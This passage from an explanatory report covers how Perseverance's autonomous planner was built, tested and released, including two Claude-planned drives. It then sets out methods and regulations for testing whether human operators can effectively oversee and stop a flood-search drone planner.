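Operators enter these limits in a planning tool called COCPIT. A time window can follow Mars time or depend on an event such as sunset, and operators can narrow it to a single moment. They can also require one activity to finish successfully before another starts. COCPIT leaves out some of the more complicated conditions that the flight software accepts, because Connell and colleagues wanted to limit the mental load on operators who plan against a deadline.

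Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mission Systems Engineering*, say that users already know what they want and that the key is getting them to state it openly. But an earlier study of Mars operations, *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), found significant challenges in eliciting operators' intentions. For example, a scientist may ask for a photograph at noon because of the light or because noon was free, and only the first reason requires a narrow time window.

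People share much of this information in conversation. Chan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Skills for Hard Missions*, observed about 45 members of the operations team over five sols, some two years after landing. Team members explained the reasons for decisions, described how particular algorithms worked and asked colleagues to confirm that they had made changes correctly. The study did not measure how many mistakes this prevented, but it shows how much work goes into the constraints that reach the rover.

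### Why an activity did not fit

The ground team's scheduler, Copilot, uses the same core algorithm as the rover's onboard scheduler. Operators have used Copilot since the landing in February 2021, so they had more than two years to learn how it behaved before the rover started scheduling its own activities.

When Copilot leaves out an activity, a tool called Crosscheck looks for the reason by rerunning the scheduler with part of the priority list to find the earliest point at which the activity no longer fits. Each run halves the number of possible points, so five runs are enough for a list of 32 activities. Operators then know that changing anything lower on the list will not help.

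Crosscheck next looks for the smallest set of constraints that have no time in common, much like the tool that identified conflicting delivery requirements. It checks constraints one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes. Agrawal and colleagues never needed sets larger than three in realistic plans. For example, an activity's permitted hours might end before the activity it depends on has finished. The operator can extend those hours or move the earlier activity.

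A shortage of energy usually has several causes, so Crosscheck lists everything that has used energy up to a chosen time. In one example, heating for the wheels and arm accounted for about 92 per cent of the listed energy. An operator could save more by moving a drive to a warmer hour than by removing a few small computing tasks.

During weekly tests before landing, planners could usually tell from Crosscheck's notes what they had to change. Some didn't understand its scheduling terms, and new users needed training. Agrawal and colleagues report no comparison with planners who lacked the tool and no count of wrong corrections, so the tests are evidence that people found Crosscheck usable but don't show whether it improved their decisions.

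### What surprised experienced operators

Hazelrig and colleagues found that experienced operators expected the rover to save energy where it could. If an activity may start at any time between 9:00 and noon, a person might wait for the air to warm up. The planner usually starts it at 9:00 and uses more energy for heating. The team trained operators to expect activities to start at the earliest permitted time nine times out of ten, and added ground software that looks for more efficient start times within each activity's permitted window.

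The planner also dropped activities for seemingly trivial reasons. If a part was colder than predicted, heating it could take so long that the activity missed its latest start time by a few minutes. The ground software now adds a "helper" activity when a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility. The helper starts 20 minutes earlier, which makes the rover wake up and begin heating sooner (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*). This uses extra energy but makes the activity more likely to run. Hazelrig and colleagues preferred an automatic remedy because training everyone to apply it by hand would have been very difficult.

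One welcome surprise is that optional activities often run even when the ground model predicts that no energy will be left for them, because the ground team estimates energy cautiously. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96 per cent of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 per cent to the rover's other activities.

The planner applied one limit too literally. The battery must not charge beyond 99.999 per cent, so the planner kept the rover's computer awake to use up energy. *Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) explains that this drained the battery more than sending the surplus through a resistor would have. As in many of the cockpit cases, the software worked as designed but did something its users would not have chosen. Hazelrig and colleagues add that the mission still used three power models in 2025 and had not reconciled them, so operators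 could get different predictions for the same plan.

### Testing the planner before release

The test campaign began in October 2021. Developers of autonomous software for earlier spacecraft had mainly tested whole scenarios. Reich and Chien thought this was not enough for a more complicated vehicle on the changeable surface of Mars. They first tested individual functions, such as heating, sleep, activity dependencies and fault response, and then full scenarios.

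For most tests, the team ran the real flight software with simulated hardware, several times faster than real time. They used slower tests on a flight computer where necessary, and a nearly identical rover on Earth to check the system as a whole. Reich and Chien count 182 test cases and 59 problem reports from testing. Parjan and Gaines (2024) say in *In OBP We Trust* that the tests for the first release covered 154 requirements. Reich and Chien later list 139, so the two accounts evidently count requirements differently.

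Perseverance was already working on Mars, so the engineers could convert hundreds of sols of real plans into a form the new planner could run. They also had measurements of temperatures, battery charge and how long activities had taken, so they dropped the formal Monte Carlo campaign, which would have run the planner many times under randomly varied conditions. Reich and Chien judged that the real plans had replaced this campaign, but added that the campaign would have been critical if the planner had been in control at landing.

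Real plans have an advantage over invented ones because they contain combinations of activities that operators use. But operators had written the real plans for fixed times, and might combine activities differently once the planner gave them more freedom. The engineers had data from about 500 sols, and a Martian year lasts about 669, so the data could not cover every season. The tests of individual functions helped fill such gaps because engineers could set temperatures that the rover had not yet encountered.

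### Checking each plan and reconstructing what happened

Before sending a daily plan, the team runs it through a simulator called SSim, which uses real flight software modules and starts from the rover's latest data. SSim simulates both the first schedule and later revisions, but it has to predict temperatures, battery charge and activity lengths, so it may revise the plan at different times than the rover does.

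Hazelrig and colleagues originally intended to "simulate the multiverse" by examining many possible outcomes and preventing the bad ones before approving a plan. They later settled on simulating the most likely conditions and fixing the problems that appeared. They argue that the rover's routine makes this adequate. Cameras mostly work in daylight, several instruments share a mast or arm, and the team doesn't send plans that might turn a day of driving into a day of drilling.

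Simulating one likely day saves time, but relies on the planner's limits and the rover's fault protection to handle less likely conditions. This is reasonable when the order of the day's activities is largely fixed and the rover can usually retry a missed activity later. The simulation gives little information about how often the planner would fail in unusual weather.

Operators then reconstruct what the rover did. It sends back a summary of each schedule and the conditions at the start of the cycle. A record of every step would be too much data to transmit from Mars, so a diagnostic program called test_gen recreates the steps by rerunning the scheduling code from those conditions. This is a practical use of storing a planner's inputs to explain its revisions. The rerun can show that a cold motor delayed a drive, but not whether the temperature sensor was right.

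Another tool, AutoRML, rewrites the team's plan with the times from the rover's latest schedule. The original plan used to be a good enough guide to what the rover had done, but now the next day's team could misjudge the remaining energy if it assumed that every activity had happened at the planned time. The rewritten plan also gives the simulator its starting point for the next day.

### Training and release in stages

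Between May and July 2023, the team gave the planner control of the real rover in three steps. The planner first ran harmless dummy activities for about 30 minutes, then handled sleep, heating and communication periods along with more dummy activities. Finally, it controlled real work for a whole sol. In August, the operations team rehearsed the complete process with the rover on Earth.

More than 150 staff took part in seven training sessions with over ten hours of material. Teams also practised planning with the new tools and switching between the old and new systems. For about the first six months of use, a planner specialist called the OBP Chair joined the operations team to help check plans and interpret the results. Other engineers then took over these duties.

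The first release could stretch or shorten activities but had to keep them in order. The ground software added constraints to every plan to limit how far start times could move. The second release allowed reordering, optional activities and longer drives. The last of the capabilities the operations team wanted became available in May 2024. Waldram reports that some other functions will stay switched off because their benefits would not justify the effort of testing and supporting them.

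The team also wrote down when it would consider returning to the old system. A ten-hour planning shift was acceptable on the first day, but repeated shifts of eight hours or more for single-sol plans would lead to a review. Any worrying behaviour in the heating system would probably mean going back. Setting these conditions beforehand makes it harder to excuse each new problem as temporary.

### Problems and gains in flight

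From October 2023 to March 2025, the mission recorded 159 anomaly reports, 25 of them about the new system. The team found far more of the underlying problems on the ground than on the rover. Six reports were about failed activities. Waldram attributes more than half of these to errors in heating data, which staff still had to review by hand, and most of the rest to the flight software. In one case, the rover rejected a whole plan after receiving it in an unusual way.

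The team kept using the planner despite these problems. By 25 September 2025, according to Chien, it had run 384 plans over 656 sols and completed 10,688 scheduling cycles. The team had returned to the old system only in special circumstances, such as a software update or the period when the Sun blocks communication with Mars.

Gaines credits the planner with nearly 800 metres of extra driving in its first year, including up to 75 metres in a single drive. The planner could start drives earlier and let them continue while the battery had enough charge. It also improved some measurements by avoiding unnecessary heating of an instrument. Planning shifts also became shorter. Hazelrig and colleagues report an average of under six hours for single-sol plans, while Waldram gives 6.5 hours overall, still above the original goal of five.

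The figure for extra distance depends on an estimate of how far the rover would have gone under the old system. More experienced staff and better ground tools may also have helped shorten the shifts. The figures are good evidence that the planner was useful, but they can't be used to separate its effect from that of the other changes.

### Two drives planned by Claude

In December 2025, JPL tested another kind of planner on the ground. It used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to choose waypoints, the points along a route where the rover begins a new set of instructions. Human drivers normally choose these points. The rover's own navigation software steers it around obstacles between waypoints.

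Claude worked from orbital images and slope data. It joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, which describe the rover's predicted position and condition. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

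The engineers made minor changes first. Where the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, ground-level images showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says Claude had not seen those images. JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account unless JPL meant only the orbital material.

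The number of variables is a poor measure of how thorough the check was, because a simulator can calculate all of them from one mistaken map. In this case, people with a better view of the ground improved the route. A reviewer with only Claude's images would have been less likely to notice the problem.

Two successful drives are too few to estimate a failure rate. Anthropic reports that engineers expect the method to halve route-planning time, but this is a forecast, and the company has an interest in the result. A larger trial would need to record whether the rover arrived, every change engineers made, and how long they spent reviewing.

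### Using these methods with less time and fewer people

A flood command post could not copy the rover's process. The rover's team spends about six hours preparing a plan for one sol, and training 150 people for ten hours each takes 1,500 hours of staff time. The flood operator may have two minutes and one colleague to ask. If the rover misses an observation, the team can often schedule it for another sol, but a person stranded on a rooftop may not be able to wait for rescue.

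Several of the rover team's precautions would still be practical for the command post, including saving the planner's inputs and using separate safety monitors. During the first missions, the command post could fix the order of each drone's tasks and let the planner change only their times. Someone who knows the planner well could also be on duty beside the operator during those missions. Leaving rarely needed functions switched off would reduce testing and training.

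A new flood team should be more cautious about copying the rover team's decisions to drop random testing and to simulate only the most likely day. The rover team had hundreds of real plans and a fairly regular routine. A new flood team would have few past missions to replay, and its busiest days would probably be its least predictable. It would be closer to the rover team's position at landing, when Reich and Chien say Monte Carlo testing would have been critical.

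## Testing whether the oversight works

The rover team tested its planner, trained its staff and rehearsed the whole process before release. A flood command post could do all of this and still not know how often its operators would stop a bad plan. It can measure this only by giving them some bad plans and counting how many they stop.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, which means knowing what the system is doing and what could go wrong, and intervention, which means being able to stop, override or change it. A test has to cover both, because an operator can spot a fault but have no time to act on it. The test should also include the real displays, machine checks and radio traffic, because an operator with nothing else to do will probably catch more faults than they would on a busy night.

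### Pausing the task to ask questions

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably follow. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique to measure it. The tester freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions, then compares the answers with the simulator's record. In a similar test, Roth and Schulte asked helicopter pilots to mark their drones on an empty map.

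For the flood search, the questions might be:

- Which drones have left their search lines?
- Why did the planner switch from plan A to plan B?
- If the wind drops in the next five minutes, what will the drones do?

The planner's log contains the answers to the first two questions. To answer the third, the tester reruns the planner from its stored inputs with calm air. The third question is a good check on the second, because its answer depends on whether the wind or the weights caused the switch. The tester needs to ask each kind of question many times, since an operator choosing between two answers will guess right half the time.

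*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) examined 14 systematic reviews and found 38 tools for measuring situation awareness, most with limited evidence of how well they work. Endsley's technique had some of the most extensive evidence but also raised concerns about usability. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* that the technique needs a simulator. They tried recording brain activity as an alternative that would not interrupt the task. A simpler option during live work is to ask the operator a question over the radio and time the response, because the operator can look up the answer.

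Operators who answer the questions well may still make poor decisions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance. The tester therefore also has to measure what operators do when a plan is wrong. Separate sessions are preferable for this, because pausing to ask questions may make operators more attentive.

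### Planting faults among sound revisions

The tester prepares faulty and sound revisions and presents them in random order. The faults should be ones that could get past the machine checks, such as:

- a route across the helicopter approach, after someone has left the ban out of the model
- a switch away from plan A because of a false battery table
- weights that do not match the command post's latest orders
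- an unexplained revision, in which the drones change course and the notice gives no cause or the wrong one

The tester should write down the right response to each revision before the test. An unexplained revision may be a good plan, so the right response might be to hold it and ask what caused it. A colleague should try to find each fault from the operator's displays, with no time limit. If the colleague can't find it, the displays lack something the operator needs, and better training won't help.

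Some of the sound revisions should look strange, such as one that sends a drone the long way round to avoid the wind. Otherwise an operator could score well by rejecting anything unusual. If the plan validator stops a planted fault before the operator sees it, the tester should count it as caught by the validator and leave it out of the operator's score.

### Measuring time and outcome

Suppose a notice of a faulty revision appears at 14:20 and the drones will turn at 14:22. The operator queries the revision 50 seconds after the notice appears and objects at 95 seconds, with 25 seconds to spare. The tester should record both times, because a long delay before the query suggests that the notice is hard to see or understand, while a long delay between the query and the objection suggests that the controls or the procedure are slow.

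The share of all planted faults that operators stopped before the deadline is a better measure than the average time they took to catch a fault. That average leaves out the faults they missed, so it can be short even if they missed most of them.

To find out whether an intervention helped, the tester reruns the simulation from the same moment, with the same weather, but leaves the faulty plan in force. An operator might spot a false battery table, which counts as a detection, but then make things worse by sending the drones back along a route that a helicopter has since entered.

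### A worked example

Suppose an operator reviews 30 faulty revisions and 120 sound ones. The operator catches 21 of the faults, or 70 per cent, and needlessly rejects 12 of the sound revisions, or 10 per cent. Of the 21 catches, 18 come before the deadline, and in 16 of those the intervention improves the outcome, so the operator prevents harm from only 53 per cent of the 30 faults.

With only 30 faults, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the detection rate is wide, running from about 52 to 83 per cent. If the command post requires a rate of at least 80 per cent, this result cannot show whether the operator meets the requirement. The operator would have to catch at least 29 of the 30 faults for the whole interval to lie above 80 per cent.

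As with the simulator runs, the results have to be independent, so the planted faults should differ. Pooling several people's results can also mislead. In the hospital test of wrong margins, three physicists caught every error and two caught none, so the pooled rate of 60 per cent did not reflect how any of them performed.

The detection rate alone would reward an operator who rejects everything. Signal detection theory solves this by combining it with the rate of needless rejections in a sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d prime"). The theory assumes that every revision arouses some suspicion, that faulty ones arouse more on average, and that the operator rejects any revision above a certain threshold. The index is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

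d′ = z(detection rate) − z(needless rejection rate) = z(0.70) − z(0.10) = 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.8

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means the operator cannot tell faulty revisions from sound ones, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains. With this many revisions, the 95 per cent interval for the operator's d′ is roughly 1.2 to 2.4.

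| Operator | Faults caught, out of 30 | Sound revisions rejected, out of 120 | Revisions accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator in the example | 21 | 12 | 78% | 1.8 |
| Someone who rejects 33 revisions at random | about 7 | about 26 | 78% | about 0 |
| Someone who rejects everything | 30 | 120 | 0% | 0 |

The formula strictly fails for someone who rejects every revision, because z is infinite at 100 per cent. But anyone who rejects faulty and sound revisions at the same lower rate has a d′ of zero, however high that rate is, so rejecting everything can be treated as a d′ of zero too.

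### Why trust and acceptance do not answer the question

The first two people in the table accept the same share of revisions, but one of them is guessing, so an acceptance rate cannot show whether anyone is reading the plans. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that two designs can lead to the same accuracy while shifting how much evidence people require before they act, which changes the kinds of mistakes they make. Experts in the subject showed this shift too.

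A trust rating measures how the operator feels about the planner. High trust is dangerous if the planner is unreliable, but the rating can't distinguish this from justified trust. Operators' ratings of their own awareness have a similar weakness. SA Technologies lists a 2020 meta-analysis by Endsley on how such ratings diverge from objective measures. Both kinds of rating can still help explain a poor result, for example if operators who miss faults turn out to be very confident.

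### When faults are rare

In the example, one revision in five was faulty. In real work, perhaps one in 50 would be, and operators who rarely see a fault may become slower to suspect one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that people find failures particularly hard to detect when a system is highly reliable.

Signal detection theory predicts how much detection would fall if the operator's d′ stayed at 1.8 but the threshold for rejecting a revision rose:

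| Sound revisions needlessly rejected | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| 10% | 70% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 2% | 40% |
| 1% | 30% |

An operator with a higher threshold is not necessarily being careless, because the best threshold depends on how common faults are and how serious each kind of mistake is. When one revision in five is faulty, the rates in the example are about the best possible for someone with this d′ who considers a missed fault twice as bad as a needless rejection. When one in 50 is faulty, the best threshold for the same person is so high that they would catch only about 19 per cent of faults. To justify keeping the original threshold, they would have to consider a missed fault about 25 times as bad as a needless rejection. The command post should therefore tell operators how serious it considers a missed fault, because they may otherwise settle on a threshold it would not have chosen.

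These results are calculated, and real operators may adjust more or less than the theory predicts. If one revision in 50 is faulty, a direct test with 30 faults needs 1,500 revisions, which would take about three months at 16 a day. The command post could spread the faults over many training shifts and several operators. It could also plant them in live work, but only if separate software reliably cancels any planted revision that an operator accepts.

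### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable overseers, as appropriate, to:

- understand its limits and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
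- override it or decide not to use it
- stop it in a safe state

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The regulation's main reason is that standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use before the relevant date need to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

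Whether Article 14 would cover the flood planner depends on the planner's purpose. Annex III includes systems that dispatch emergency first response services or set priorities for dispatching them, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A planner that sends out rescue boats would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether one that only moves camera drones would. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) devote a section to this category.

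Annex I, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers drones and their remote controls. Article 14 does not apply directly to that part of the annex, but the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it makes aviation rules. A planner would not be exempt just because it doesn't use machine learning, since the 2026 regulation lists systems based on search and optimisation among its types of AI.

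Planting faults would test whether overseers can notice anomalies, and pausing to ask them questions would show whether they interpret the planner's output correctly. Unannounced drills could measure how long it takes to bring every drone to a safe state. To test for automation bias, the command post could show operators the same faulty plans with and without the planner's recommendation and compare how many they accept.

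Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast this kind of testing with a checklist of items such as whether a stop button exists and whether staff have had training. A checklist takes few resources, but oversight that doesn't work can still pass it. Experiments take more resources, need specialists, and may not apply to other settings. Langer and colleagues suggest, as one option, starting with a checklist and testing where its results are unclear. Testing from the start makes more sense when a missed fault could leave someone stranded on a roof.

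Article 14 does not specify how many faults an overseer must catch, how quickly, or how often the test must be repeated. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

### The airworthiness rule for flight-crew equipment

Section 25.1302 of the US airworthiness rules, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* (eCFR), deals with the kind of cockpit problem that pilots reported with flight management systems. It covers equipment that the crews of large transport aeroplanes use in flight, so it would not apply to the flood planner, but its requirements are a useful model. The equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the crew must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. Where safety depends on it, the crew must also be aware of the effects of their actions. As far as practicable,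 the equipment must help them manage errors reasonably expected in service.

The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) gives non-mandatory guidance on one acceptable way to show compliance. It advises manufacturers to involve the FAA early and agree on which features need extra scrutiny. It recommends more scrutiny for features that are novel, complex or closely connected to other systems, and a planner that revises its own plans would probably be all three.

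An exhaustive search that found no states that look alike but behave differently would be good evidence that the equipment is unambiguous. To test predictability, testers could pause a simulator and ask trained crews what the automation will do next. The rule sets no pass mark for such a test. The guidance also lets manufacturers assume that the crew is qualified and trained on the equipment, so compliance would not show that a volunteer with 45 minutes of training could use it safely.

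"Predictable" is also hard to apply to software that can write a plan nobody has seen, because an operator cannot be expected to foresee every leg of every route. The term could reasonably mean that the operator can predict when the planner may revise the plan, how much it may change, and which limits it will keep.

### European work on AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules specifically for AI. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) groups systems into levels 0 to 3. The flood planner would be at Level 2 while it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 if it worked with little or no real-time human intervention. EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

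Much of this work is still in draft. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also invited comments until 12 August 2026 on a draft concept paper that adds guidance on Level 3 and on symbolic AI, which includes classical planning.

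An organisation can already collect the kind of evidence EASA's paper describes by planting faults in simulations of both routine nights and nights with failed radios and several emergencies. The paper says AI tools may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. A plan validator alone would not meet this condition, because it cannot detect wrong weights. The paper sets no detection rate or response time, and the final specifications may differ from the drafts.

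### Acceptance checklist

The figures below are examples for the flood search. The command post should set its own before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. The operator in the worked example would pass the third check but fail the second.

| Check | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Operators know what the planner is doing, why, and what it will do next | At least 90% correct on each kind of question at unannounced pauses |
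| Each operator catches planted faults | The 95% interval lies above 80%, for example 29 of 30 |
| Each operator accepts sound revisions | The 95% interval for needless rejections lies below 20%, for example 15 of 120 or fewer |
| Operators act in time | They stop at least 80% of all planted faults before the deadline |
| Interventions help | At least 90% improve the outcome in simulator reruns, and none breaks a hard limit |
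| Detection holds up when faults are rare | Operators together catch at least 80% of 30 or more faults, planted at a rate of one in 50 revisions |
| The stop control works | Every drone reaches a safe state within the agreed time in 20 out of 20 unannounced drills |
| The log explains each revision | Someone who was not present identifies the cause of every planted revision from the log alone |
| The results are still current | The planner, displays and limits in use are the same versions as in the test |
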